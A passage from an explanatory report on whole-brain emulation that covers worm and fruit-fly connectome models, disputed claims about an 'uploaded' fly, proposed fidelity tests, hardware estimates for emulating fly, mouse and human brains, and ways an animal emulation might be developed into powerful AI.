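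A test of learning would give the animal and the model the same experience and compare what they do afterwards, including their mistakes. For example, the experiments on linked memories suggest that an emulated mouse should link its memories of two enclosures it explored five hours apart, but not of two it explored seven days apart. Zanichelli and colleagues' scale for learning runs from seconds through days to years.

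The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that all such tests should measure how closely an emulation corresponds to the original animal, not how well it performs. An emulated mouse that solved a maze faster than any real mouse would have something wrong with it, though the same result would be a success for a conventional AI agent. An AI engineer may not care about correspondence for its own sake, but it is the main reason to expect an emulation to handle tasks it hasn't been tested on.

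### Forty years with the worm's wiring

A wiring map alone is not enough to emulate a roundworm, or somebody would have done it long ago. The 1986 connectome recorded about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles. Modellers published a simulation of the worm's crawling in 1991, and others planned a comprehensive model later that decade but never built it. In 2005 the Virtual C. elegans project simulated motor control, using machine learning to estimate unmeasured values. Nemaload, which ran from 2011 to 2013, was meant to use light to control and study the worm's neurons, but the methods were still immature.

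OpenWorm, an open project that began in 2011, is the longest-running attempt. Its contributors simulate the worm from ion channels up to a body moving through fluid. Electrical recordings exist for only a few of the worm's channels, so the contributors inferred many values from related channels in other species. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the nervous system sends signals to the muscles but receives none from the body. The simulated worm can crawl, but OpenWorm's contributors have yet to reproduce a real worm's ability to follow chemical trails, seek out its preferred temperature and learn which smells go with food.

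In BAAIWorm, the 2024 model with detailed neurons, the neurons control a simulated body with 96 muscles, and what the body senses as it moves affects their next commands. The model's connection strengths stay fixed throughout its zigzag crawl. Its makers compared how strongly the activity of pairs of neurons is correlated in the model and in real worms, and found a mean squared error of 0.076. This is a typical error of about 0.28 per pair, on a scale from −1 to 1. Since they had tuned the synapses to match real activity, the score mostly measures how well the tuning worked.

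Deleting the model's synapses, gap junctions or neuron branches disrupted its activity and impaired forward movement. This confirms that the model depends on its connections, but almost any network tuned to crawl would too. Experimenters could test the model's fidelity by blocking the same connections in living worms and checking whether the worms fail in the same way.

Modellers still lack much of the data they need to emulate a worm faithfully. The best large set of recordings covers only half of the worm's neurons, in 16-minute sessions. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation includes them. Between two worms of the same age and sex, 40–50% of the synaptic connections can also differ, so a modeller who combines one worm's wiring with another's recordings may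 be using the wrong wiring for the recorded worm.

Davy Deng, another doctoral student at MIT, concludes from this history that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. The evidence from the worm supports him, though the worm may also be unusually difficult to simulate. Few of its neurons spike, it relies heavily on signals that bypass synapses, and its body bends constantly under the microscope. Its data also come from many laboratories that didn't coordinate their methods. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed stimulating every neuron in turn to learn how each one converts inputs to outputs. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments but published no budget.

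### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards slices of banana, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and then eating. A display beside the fly showed flickering neurons. On 8 March the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Two days later the company's technical post *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) described the fly more modestly, as an assembly of existing models.

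| Part | What Eon used | Role of the connectome |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | Shiu's model of identical simple neurons | Supplies the wiring |
| Taste and touch | Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons | Supplies the neurons; Eon chose how strongly to activate them |
| Vision | Lappalainen's trained model of motion detection | Supplies the wiring, but vision has little effect on behaviour |
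| Commands to the body | A few of the fly's 1,000-plus descending neurons, which link brain and nerve cord | Supplies the neurons; Eon chose what each one does to the body |
| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies | None |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, with 87 joints, based on X-ray scans of a fly | None |

The program runs the brain for 15 milliseconds, passes its commands to the body, runs the body for 15 milliseconds and sends the new sensations back to the brain. The neurons DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, and MN9, the motor neuron from Shiu's sugar experiments, triggers feeding. A neuron firing 100 times a second fires only once or twice in each step, and Eon acknowledges that the step may be too long for some behaviours.

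In Eon's simulation, the connectome helps choose what the fly does but does not move its legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command such as "walk forward" into coordinated steps, and Eon's model has none of them. Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. That is reasonable for studying steering, but it means that the walking, the most lifelike part of the video, is not evidence about the brain model.

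*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script could replace the brain by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. NeuroMechFly's developers had already shown similar behaviour without a connectome. Carboncopies suggests that even a random generator could look like a fly if it controlled such a body. Random commands would produce a convincing gait, but they would be unlikely to steer the fly to a banana. The video is therefore weak evidence that taste signals reach the correct steering neurons. Eon would have to compare the connectome with a script or with scrambled wiring to make that evidence stronger, and its post reports no such comparison.

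Accounts differ on the accuracy figure that accompanied the video and on what it measures. Wissner-Gross's original post, which Human Progress excerpted, stated that the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". In *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, the journalist Webb Wright reported that 95% was how closely the firing of virtual neurons matched that of real ones. Andregg wrote of "91% behavior accuracy", which The Verge found impossible to interpret in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). Promotional text for Eon Systems' website describes the 91% as a match with the real fly's neural responses.

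Both numbers appear to come from the study by Shiu and colleagues, published more than a year before the embodied fly existed. The 91% is their model's overall score on the predictions they could test, and the 95% is probably its score on proboscis extension alone, where it was right about 101 of 106 cell types. Neither figure measures how closely the simulated neurons' firing matches a real fly's from moment to moment, or how well the virtual fly walks, steers or forages.

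The same website text includes the claim "No hand-coded behaviors. No machine learning", but the technical post describes connections to the body that Eon set by hand and walking controllers that learned by imitation. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and now works at Eon, was more careful, telling a reporter for The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly was not a full copy and that "embodied model" might be a better name. Andregg defended his claim by saying that uploading comes in degrees. The *Preserving Hope* essay replies that, by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body. Eon's technical post says that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing from the model.

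### A fly brain plays Doom

The release of the male fly's connectome on 3 September 2026 prompted a much larger wave of demonstrations. Within days, developers had connected the map to video games. Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, connected it to Minecraft on 5 September, according to 虎嗅网's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026), a Chinese article about the demonstrations. Events in the game stimulate the model, and the model's activity influences whether the fly takes off, grooms or looks for food.

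Gizmodo (2026) reports that Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, connected the map to the shooting game Doom. Each frame stimulates sensory neurons, and the resulting activity operates the controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons as a teaching signal, but the model can learn from this only if the developer has also added a learning rule. Another developer, Jessica Paquette, connected the map to Super Mario 64, where Mario jumps about and repeatedly bumps into walls. *Google mapped the brain and nervous system of a fruit fly* (Bentley, 2026) also lists the rhythm game Beat Saber. Other people used the model to park a car, slice kebabs and trade cryptocurrency.

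Mineault looked for these projects' source code and found that most of those he could inspect do not run a full loop from sensation to action. The Beat Saber fly overlearned a single song and makes little use of what it sees. In other projects, the developer trains a flexible program on top of the connectome, and that program plays the game. Others retrain the connections themselves with standard machine learning. Mineault enjoys the results but says that in these cases "the connectome is beside the point". Getting an intact connectome to control a body through its own sensory and motor pathways is still a research problem.

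Even if the loop between a fly brain model and Doom worked perfectly, the model's play would be little evidence that it is faithful. No real fly has played Doom, so nobody knows what a faithful model would do with the controls, and there is no real behavior to compare it with.

### The digital sphinx

Bing Wen Brunton and John Tuthill at the University of Washington had tested the same concern in an experiment that spring. They already knew of Eon's work because the company had approached them about a collaboration in early 2025. About two weeks after Eon's announcement, their team posted a preprint, *The digital sphinx*, which the journal eLife published with three reviews in August 2026. They connected a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body and trained the combination to walk.

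The brain is a network of 302 neurons wired according to the roundworm's connectome, and its internal settings never change. The body is a physical simulation of a fly, which sends sensory information to the worm's neurons. A trainable artificial network connects the worm's motor neurons to the fly's leg muscles. The team trained it by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many slightly different actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. The reward depended on how closely the legs matched the movements of walking flies.

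The sphinx learned to walk realistically. No worm has legs, and the worm's wiring contains nothing about how to use six of them, so the skill had to come from the training. The reason is easier to see in symbols. If r(t) is the activity of the worm's neurons, s(t) the signals from the body, W the worm's wiring and y(t) the commands to the legs, then

r(t+1) = f(W r(t) + s(t))

y(t) = D(r(t))

Training adjusts D, the network that reads the worm's activity, and leaves W unchanged. A network with loops turns its input into many signals that rise and fall at different times. With enough of these signals, a flexible D can combine them into a walk for almost any W. Engineers call this reservoir computing, and it often works with random connections. Brunton's team argues that a random network would have worked as well as the worm's.

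They conclude that a model built partly from real biological data can produce lifelike behaviour without being biologically faithful. They want modellers to build from measurements and to make predictions that experiments could prove wrong. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia made a similar point about Eon, telling The Transmitter that any random network connected to the same body might produce a walking fly.

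The sphinx does not replicate Eon's fly, because Eon had released no code and Brunton's team had to choose its own task and design. By Eon's account, its engineers picked a few descending neurons by hand and linked them to existing walking controllers, while the sphinx uses a trained network to read the worm's neurons. In both, the walking comes from a trained component outside the brain model. The sphinx shows that a good gait is no evidence for the brain model, but it does not test whether Eon's fly steers for the right reasons.

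The reviewers agreed with the warning but criticised the evidence. One pointed out that the team had not tested its claim that a random network would do equally well, and asked for versions with a random network, a shuffled connectome and some simple source of changing signals in place of the worm. The same reviewer thought the warning should cover every model with many adjustable values, whatever the training method, and noted that some modellers defend reinforcement learning as a stand-in for the tuning that happens as an animal develops.

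Two reviewers doubted that the sphinx is as meaningless as it looks. A crawling worm bends rhythmically from side to side, and biologists think rhythm-generating circuits also drive a fly's legs. The training may therefore have used a real rhythm in the worm's wiring. If so, the same method might fail for behaviour that isn't rhythmic, such as navigating by sight. One reviewer also asked how the team would have recognised a useless model if it had used a fly's brain and sensible sensory connections. eLife published the original preprint without revisions, so it contains neither extra controls nor an answer to that question.

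### Controls for a sound test

Modellers can partly test whether an emulation is faithful by repeating every demonstration with a shuffled connectome that keeps each neuron's number of inputs and outputs. If they retrain the interface from scratch with the same effort, the difference in performance shows what the specific wiring contributes. Shiu's feeding circuit and the fly network that learned addition both passed versions of this test. If the shuffled connectome does just as well, the original may still be accurate, but the behaviour is not evidence that it is, and an engineer who only wanted the behaviour did not need the map.

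Comparing the emulation with a simple script is also useful. If a script with three rules about dust and sugar does as well as a model of the whole brain, the task is too easy to show whether the model is faithful. Harder tests could put two needs in conflict, such as by placing food beside a threat, or change the emulated fly's hunger to see whether its choices shift as a real fly's do.

Modellers also need to choose the interface before the test and keep it unchanged, as Minnick's team did with its second fly. When the simulated body turned the wrong way, it revealed a failure that a promotional video would not show and gave modellers a particular fault to look for.

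The best way to test the reviewer's hypothetical, a fly brain in a fly body with reasonable sensory inputs, is with interventions that were not used to build it. Experimenters would silence a named neuron in living flies and check whether silencing it in the model changes behaviour in the same direction and by a similar amount. A flexible interface can be trained to produce walking, but it can't be trained to match the results of experiments left out of its training data. This test can't be run on the sphinx, because its brain contains no fly neurons to silence.

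Another check is to compare activity inside the model with activity in a real brain. A ring of neurons in the fly's brain acts as a compass, and a patch of activity moves round the ring as the fly turns. Carboncopies asks whether a digital fly has the same compass. If the compass appeared without anyone training the model to produce it, that would be strong evidence that the emulation is faithful, because the interface to the legs doesn't need one. Carboncopies also asks whether the digital fly moves between internal states as a real fly does, and about an individual's specific memories, which matter far more for copying a person than for building an AI.

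Experimenters could already try a simple version of the test for learning on the fly model that forms memories of smells. They would punish real flies while exposing them to one smell and then another, give the model the same sequence, and compare how much of the first memory survives in each. A faithful model would keep about as much as the flies do, even if that is less than the present model keeps.

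## Computing power and memory needed, from fly to human

One modern chip is roughly enough to emulate a fly's brain. On current estimates, a mouse brain would take tens of chips, which a university laboratory could rent, and a human brain would take tens of thousands. These numbers could be wrong by a large factor, because nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs.

### Neurons, synapses and steps

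A simulation advances in small steps, typically 0.1 milliseconds long, so it takes 10,000 of them to cover one second of brain time. In the simplest kind of program, the computer updates every neuron and every synapse at every step. The arithmetic it has to do, in operations per second (FLOP/s), is then:

steps per second × (neurons × operations per neuron + synapses × operations per synapse)

Zanichelli and colleagues make this calculation at two levels of detail. The simple level uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which need at most about 4 operations per step, and synapses whose response rises and fades smoothly. Each of these synapses has two changing values, which take about 4 operations to update. The detailed level uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments each, which need 345 operations per step, and Tsodyks–Markram synapses, which can run low on neurotransmitter and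 need 8 operations. Neither level includes long-term learning.

For a fly at the detailed level, each step takes 48 million operations for the neurons (140,000 × 345) and 400 million for the synapses (50 million × 8). At 10,000 steps per second, that comes to 4.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The table gives the same calculation for a mouse and a human, along with the memory needed at 16 bytes per synapse.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Simple level (FLOP/s) | Detailed level (FLOP/s) | Memory for synapses |
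|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 140,000 | 50 million | 2 × 10^12 | 4.5 × 10^12 | 0.8 gigabytes |
| Mouse | 70 million | 220 billion | 9 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^16 | 3.5 terabytes |
| Human | 86 billion | 170 trillion | 7 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 2.7 petabytes |

Simulating a detailed neuron takes 86 times as much arithmetic as simulating a simple one, but the total for a human brain only doubles. The brain has about 2,000 synapses for every neuron, and at the detailed level the synapses account for 98% of the arithmetic.

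The mouse's synapse count is the least certain figure in the table. It is 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre multiplied by a brain volume of 440 cubic millimetres, and the density is close to what the MICrONS project found in one piece of visual cortex. On their website, Zanichelli and colleagues give lower totals for a mouse, 5–10 × 10^15 FLOP/s and 1–2 terabytes, which would be consistent with about 120 billion synapses. Schons's guide gives an even lower figure, 10^14 FLOP/s, which seems to cover only the neurons.

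### Memory and traffic between chips

Computers can now do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch the numbers from memory. The H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can perform 67 × 10^12 ordinary operations a second, so the detailed fly simulation would use only 7% of its capacity. But reading 16 bytes for each of the fly's 50 million synapses, 10,000 times a second, requires moving 8 terabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so the simulation would run at less than half of real-time speed, with most of the chip's arithmetic circuits idle.

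Engineers call this problem the memory wall, and it has been getting worse for decades. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory reading speed has grown 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Memory size has lagged too. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, is about 42,000 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory.

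Large brains are also harder to simulate because they do not fit on one chip. A neuron on one chip may send spikes to thousands of neurons spread over many other chips, and the simulation cannot move on until those spikes arrive. AI companies have spent a decade learning to divide their models efficiently among thousands of chips, but most brain modellers still use a single chip or a small cluster.

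### Tens of thousands of chips for a human

The 2026 memo that estimated the cost of measuring learning rules also estimates the hardware needed to emulate a human brain, starting from the detailed level above. If every synapse had to be updated at every step, the arithmetic would require 209,000 H100 GPUs and the memory traffic about 9 million.

Most of that work is unnecessary. A neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second, so in more than 99.9% of steps no spike reaches a given synapse. Between spikes, the synapse's values decay, and a formula gives their size at any later time. The program can therefore update them only when a spike arrives, which takes about 100 operations. At one spike a second, this reduces the computation per synapse from 80,000 operations a second to 100.

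The total falls by much less than 800-fold, since Hodgkin–Huxley neurons change continuously and still need an update at every step. The memo estimates a realistic saving of 10- to 50-fold. It then adds long-term learning, which roughly doubles the arithmetic and memory per synapse. Most learning processes are slow enough to update once a second or less often, so an emulation that learns needs only a few times as much computing power as one that doesn't. Storing many of the values at half precision brings the memory back down from about 5 petabytes to 3.5.

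| What sets the number of chips | H100s, every synapse updated at every step, no learning | H100s, with the savings and learning |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 209,000 | 5,000 |
| Memory size | 34,000 | 10,000–40,000 |
| Memory traffic | 9 million | 12,000–36,000 |

The memo's final estimate is that a human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s to hold all the synapses in memory. At $2 per chip-hour, they would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The middle figure of 20,000 chips would draw about 14 megawatts, compared with roughly 20 watts for a brain.

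The lower half of this range is optimistic. To fit on 10,000 chips, an emulation would have to drop roughly the weakest three-quarters of its synapses, and nobody has tested whether a brain model still works without them. Chips also fetch scattered data at only 10–30% of their top speed. At that rate, memory traffic, which the memo treats as no longer a limit, would need about as many chips as storage does. The table's last entry comes from this calculation. If neurons fired three times a second on average instead of once, the traffic would need three times as many chips.

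Even the number of synapses in the human brain is uncertain. The memo uses 170 trillion, while Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, put it at 10^15, almost six times as many. Their count would raise the range to roughly 60,000 to 240,000 chips. They also cite an analysis that found a human-scale model with even modest realism would need far more than today's supercomputers can provide. Zanichelli and colleagues, however, think the largest AI clusters could run such a model.

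### Tens of chips for a mouse

A mouse has about 1/770 as many synapses as a human. Dividing the human estimate by 770 gives 13 to 52 H100s, or $25 to $100 an hour. Schons similarly estimates about 20 chips for a mouse brain simulated with the simplest neuron model. Newer chips have up to 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, so about 16 of them could store every synapse in a mouse brain.

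These figures depend on several assumptions about the mouse:

- its neurons need only five compartments each;
- they fire about once a second on average;
- one simple model is good enough for every synapse;
- its learning rules need no more than another 16 bytes or so per synapse.

The number of compartments per neuron could matter most. Some modellers think a faithful model of a neuron might need hundreds. After the savings on synapses, neurons account for most of the arithmetic, so 500 compartments per neuron would raise the requirement to nearly 200 chips, which is still a small cluster for an AI company. Updating a slow chemical process once a second would add little arithmetic, but storing hundreds of extra values per synapse would multiply the memory needed, and with it the number of chips.

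Running an emulation for a long time would also be affordable. At the prices above, a year of mouse experience would cost between $230,000 and $900,000, and ten years would cost $2–9 million. By the memo's estimate, a human emulation could run at most about five times faster than real time, because the chips have to finish their calculations and exchange spikes within each step. A mouse emulation should reach at least that speed if it has enough chips to carry the extra memory traffic, so it could have ten years of experience in two. Exchanging spikes may limit the speed less than in the memo's estimate. Signals take a millisecond or more to pass from one neuron to the next, and Wang and colleagues exchanged spikes only once a millisecond in one of their test simulations.

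These estimates cover only running a finished model. Zanichelli and colleagues leave out the computation needed to fit the model to data, because it varies too much from case to case for a general estimate. Fitting could take far more computation than running the model.

### What researchers have run

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain (2025) | 140,000 | 50 million | 12 Loihi 2 chips | Measured, synapse by synapse |
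| Mouse cortex (2025) | almost 10 million | 26 billion | Fugaku supercomputer | Generated from atlases of regions and cell types |
| Human cerebellum (about 2019–2021) | 68 billion | fewer than 100 per neuron | K computer, 82,944 nodes | Generated as a regular, layered pattern |
| Human-scale brain (2022–2024) | 86 billion | 48 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | Extrapolated from an MRI scan |

As the models get larger, their makers have to invent more of the wiring. Only the fly model uses a real connectome. Wang and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, moved Shiu's model of the fly brain onto Loihi 2, an experimental chip from Intel. Loihi 2 is a neuromorphic chip, meaning it stores each neuron's connections next to the circuits that process them and sends messages only when neurons spike. This avoids much of the memory wall. The team merged all the synapses between the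 same two neurons, which reduced 50 million synapses to 15 million connections.

The main difficulty was that a few fly neurons have very many connections, including one with 10,356 inputs. An earlier neuromorphic chip, IBM's TrueNorth, allowed only 256 inputs per neuron. To check the result, the team activated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons and compared the firing of the cells downstream with the original simulation. The chips ran the model orders of magnitude faster than ordinary computers do, and their advantage grew when fewer neurons were active. Shiu's model still has identical neurons and fixed connections, so the faster hardware has not made it more faithful to a fly's brain.

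Hala Point, a much larger machine at Sandia that uses the same family of chips, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. That is 16 times as many neurons as a mouse has, but only a little over half of the 220 billion synapses in the table above.

The mouse-cortex simulation is the most detailed of the large models. The Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions built it for Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that performs more than 4 × 10^17 operations a second. Dueweke (2025) reports that the model simulates the voltage and ion flow in many compartments of each neuron, across 86 regions of cortex. Earlier detailed models were smaller. One covered about 52,000 neurons of mouse visual cortex, and the Blue Brain Project, which began in Switzerland in 2005, reached 4.2 million neurons of a rat's brain.

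The team took the cells' electrical properties from recordings of real mouse neurons and the connections between regions from an atlas. They had no synapse-level map to copy, so they generated the links between individual neurons. The published simulation shows the cortex at rest. It is good evidence that a supercomputer can simulate millions of detailed neurons, but it cannot show that a mouse's cortex would work properly in software, because the model does not reproduce the wiring of any real mouse.

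*Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes how researchers in Japan simulated the human cerebellum using software designed for layered sheets of neurons. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, but the paper gives an average of only 85 synapses for each of them. That makes about 6 trillion synapses, or 3–4% of the human total. The computing power and memory needed depend mostly on the number of synapses, so the cerebellum is much easier to simulate than its neuron count suggests.

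Jianfeng Feng and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai went on to simulate 86 billion simplified neurons. They used an MRI scan of Feng's brain to guide the wiring. The scan was about a million times too coarse to show individual cells, so the connections between particular neurons are guesses. The team gave each neuron an average of about 600 synapses, less than a third of the number in the table above. When they converted the model's spikes into a predicted brain scan, it matched Feng's real scans moderately well. Schons finds this unsurprising because the model was so large and the test data so limited.

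The model ran far slower than a brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports that it took 65 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity when neurons fired seven times a second. For the version published in 2024, Schons puts the slowdown at about 120-fold, or ten hours for five minutes. Memory limited each GPU to about 6 million neurons, and the GPUs spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another. This is the only full-scale test of a human-sized network so far. It used older GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each, but it still suggests that running a more detailed brain in real time on the estimated 10,000 to 40,000 H100s will be hard.

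Software for such machines is improving. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) deals with how the computers create the network before a simulation starts.

### The 2008 range

The 2008 roadmap's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the roadmap's figures for the three levels that most participants in the Oxford workshop favoured. The table converts these figures into the number of H100 GPUs needed, counting only arithmetic and assuming no savings. The mouse figures are the human figures divided by 770.

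| Level of detail | Human (FLOP/s) | Human (H100s) | Mouse (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 15,000 | 20 |
| Electrical currents within cells | 10^22 | 150 million | 190,000 |
| Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10^25 | 150 billion | 190 million |

The memo's starting figure of 1.4 × 10^19 lies between the first two levels. The memo uses a forecast that the world's AI chips will be equivalent to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. A human emulation at the second level would need several times that, while a mouse would need as many chips as one or two of the largest AI clusters of 2024. At the third level, even a mouse would be infeasible unless modellers could update most of the chemistry far less often than the spikes. So the argument that a mouse could be emulated with relatively little computing power assumes that spikes, a few compartments and some simple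 learning rules are enough. The fly and fish models are the best place to test this assumption, because even a very detailed version of either would run on a modest cluster.

### Copying a mechanism and matching its function

In a 2020 report for the funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain without copying how the brain does them. Carlsmith compared several methods. One estimates how much of the detail in the brain's mechanisms matters to the task. Another scales up from artificial systems that already match part of the brain, such as the retina. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit. The central estimate was about 10^15 FLOP/s, 1/14,000 of the memo's starting figure for an emulation. AI Impacts quotes another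 author who compared narrow AI tasks with the brain areas that do similar work and also concluded that about 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough.

The two totals differ because they assume different amounts of computation per synapse. Carlsmith's estimate allows about 6 operations per synapse per second, which is enough to multiply an occasional spike by a connection strength and add up the results. The detailed emulation starts from 80,000, most of them used to track voltages and stores of neurotransmitter from one time step to the next. Similarly, adding two numbers takes one operation, but simulating the currents in every transistor of a calculator while it adds them takes millions. Someone who knows that the device adds can skip the currents, but someone who has only a wiring diagram has to include them, because any of them might matter.

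An emulation therefore uses extra computing power to make up for missing knowledge. Carlsmith points out that the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's way at all. But the low figure applies only to someone who already has the right software, which may be very hard to create. In a summary for Coefficient Giving, Carlsmith adds that training turns computing power and data into software that nobody knows how to write directly, so the hardware needed to run a system is only part of what is needed to create it.

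Present AI systems make the low figure look plausible. According to the memo, one running copy of a leading language model needs 8 to 16 H100s. A mouse emulation would need about as many chips as one to six such copies, and a human emulation on 20,000 chips would use as many as 1,250 to 2,500 copies. In 2024, the AI company xAI assembled a cluster of 100,000 H100s. On these estimates, it could run 2,000 to 8,000 mouse emulations or two to ten human ones. That is fewer than its advertised speed of more than 10^20 FLOP/s suggests, because the H100 reaches such speeds only with circuits designed for multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, as language models do. Brain wiring is sparse and irregular, so a brain simulation would have to use the chip's slower general-purpose circuits.

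An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second. If Carlsmith is right, that is enough to do what a human brain does, while copying a mouse's brain would take tens of H100s. An engineer who learned from the mouse which details to leave out could avoid most of that computation.

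## How an animal emulation could be turned into powerful AI

A mouse emulation would be no good at intellectual work, even if the hardware to run it were affordable. Engineers who wanted to turn it into powerful AI would have to alter it, learn something from it, or use its activity to train a different system.

| Route | What engineers would do | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge and speed up | Add cortex, run the emulation faster, make copies | A finished emulation that learns, and rules for wiring new cells |
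| Replace drives and retrain | Reward the emulation for success at human tasks | The same, plus a way to get the tasks in and the answers out |
| Extract the algorithm | Work out how the cortex learns and rewrite it efficiently | An understanding of the learning, perhaps from one region |
| Guide ordinary networks | Train a neural network to match brain activity | Recordings, or an emulation that can generate them |

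The strong version of the threshold claim allows only running the emulation faster and making more copies of it. The middle version covers enlarging or retraining a finished emulation. The weak version covers extracting the algorithm or guiding ordinary networks, because engineers could start on either one with a single well-studied piece of brain.

### Enlarging the cortex and running it faster

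With a finished mouse emulation, an AI company could easily run thousands of copies on one large cluster, perhaps each at five times normal speed. But each copy would still be a mouse brain, so the more interesting possibility is to give the emulation a bigger cortex.

A connectome lists the connections between an animal's existing neurons, so it doesn't show how to wire in new ones. An engineer could copy each cortical neuron ten times and connect each copy to a slightly different selection of the original's partners. Another option is to record which cell types connect, and over what distances, then generate extra cortex from those statistics, much as the Allen Institute's team did for its mouse-cortex simulation. Modellers also have programs that grow realistic neuron branches from simple rules. With either method, the extra cortex would contain no useful knowledge at first and the emulation's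 learning rules would have to train it, so a frozen emulation, which can't learn, could not use it at all.

The amount of hardware needed depends on how the engineer connects the new neurons. Suppose the emulated mouse brain is given ten times as many neurons throughout. If each neuron keeps the same number of synapses, the total number of synapses also grows tenfold, and the emulation needs 130 to 520 H100s instead of 13 to 52. If each neuron instead stays connected to the same share of all the others, the total grows a hundredfold, and the emulation needs 1,300 to 5,200. An AI company could afford either. Judging whether the larger brain would be any cleverer requires evidence from real animals.

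### Replacing the drives and training on human tasks

Byrnes gives an extreme example of what people might do with an emulation they understood. They could train a new one with ten times as many neurons in its cortex, and replace all its innate drives with a single drive to maximise a company's share price. He was writing about a human emulation, but engineers could try the same with a mouse emulation.

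Byrnes's account of the brain makes the idea plausible. He thinks the cortex, thalamus, cerebellum and striatum (the main input region of the basal ganglia) run large-scale learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the drives. If so, engineers could cut the signals that carry information about food and safety to dopamine neurons, and instead activate those neurons whenever the emulation did well at a chosen task. Fly modellers already do something like this when they deliver punishment by activating dopamine neurons directly.

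Finer changes to the drives would be much harder. Byrnes estimates that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain a few thousand specialised groups of neurons, and that researchers carefully characterise about ten a year. At that rate, characterising them all would take centuries. Bypassing the drives is also risky, because the same regions control sleep and waking. An engineer who disconnected too much while trying to remove hunger could also damage the learning system.

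The tasks would also have to reach the cortex in a form it can use. A mouse's cortex receives signals from whiskers, ears, eyes and nose. To teach it programming, engineers would need to convert text into patterns of spikes, and convert the cortex's output spikes back into text. If they trained a flexible network to do this, the network might do the programming too, just as the trained interface did the walking when a worm brain was connected to a fly body. Engineers could detect this by comparing results from the emulation with results from a scrambled version. A company would have a commercial reason to check, since it could otherwise be renting chips to run an emulation that contributes nothing.

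Cho's team used standard machine learning to teach the fly network addition. The result is modest evidence that animal wiring can learn a human task, but nobody has taught a whole-brain model arithmetic using the animal's own learning rules.

Training an enlarged emulation would be expensive, but not unreasonably so. An emulation with as many synapses as a human brain would need about 20,000 H100s, which together would cost $40,000 an hour. Giving it twenty years of experience at normal speed would cost about $7 billion. If the same chips ran it at five times normal speed, the training would take four years and cost $1.4 billion.

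Brains also seem to need little training relative to the work they can then do. Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) points out that raising a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of that engineer's work. An extrapolation from language models put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference, but a learning system with a ratio close to the brain's would be very attractive to an AI company.

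### Extracting the learning algorithm

An emulated mouse would be easier to experiment on than a live one. Researchers could run it through the same week twice, switching off one learning rule the second time, and see what it failed to learn. They could repeat this for each cell type and chemical signal, removing whatever made no difference. If this left a small set of equations that still learned well, engineers could rewrite them as multiplications of large tables of numbers, the operation AI chips do fastest.

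This could take much less computing power than a detailed emulation. Byrnes starts with 10^14 synapses in a human brain, each receiving a spike 0.1 to 1 times a second, and allows one operation per spike, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He then argues that implementing the brain's algorithm directly, instead of simulating the neurons that carry it out, should reduce this by a further factor of perhaps 100, so he regards 10^14 as a very cautious upper limit. That limit is 1/140,000 of the starting figure for a detailed human emulation, and roughly what one high-end gaming graphics card could do in 2023. In January 2023, Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann.

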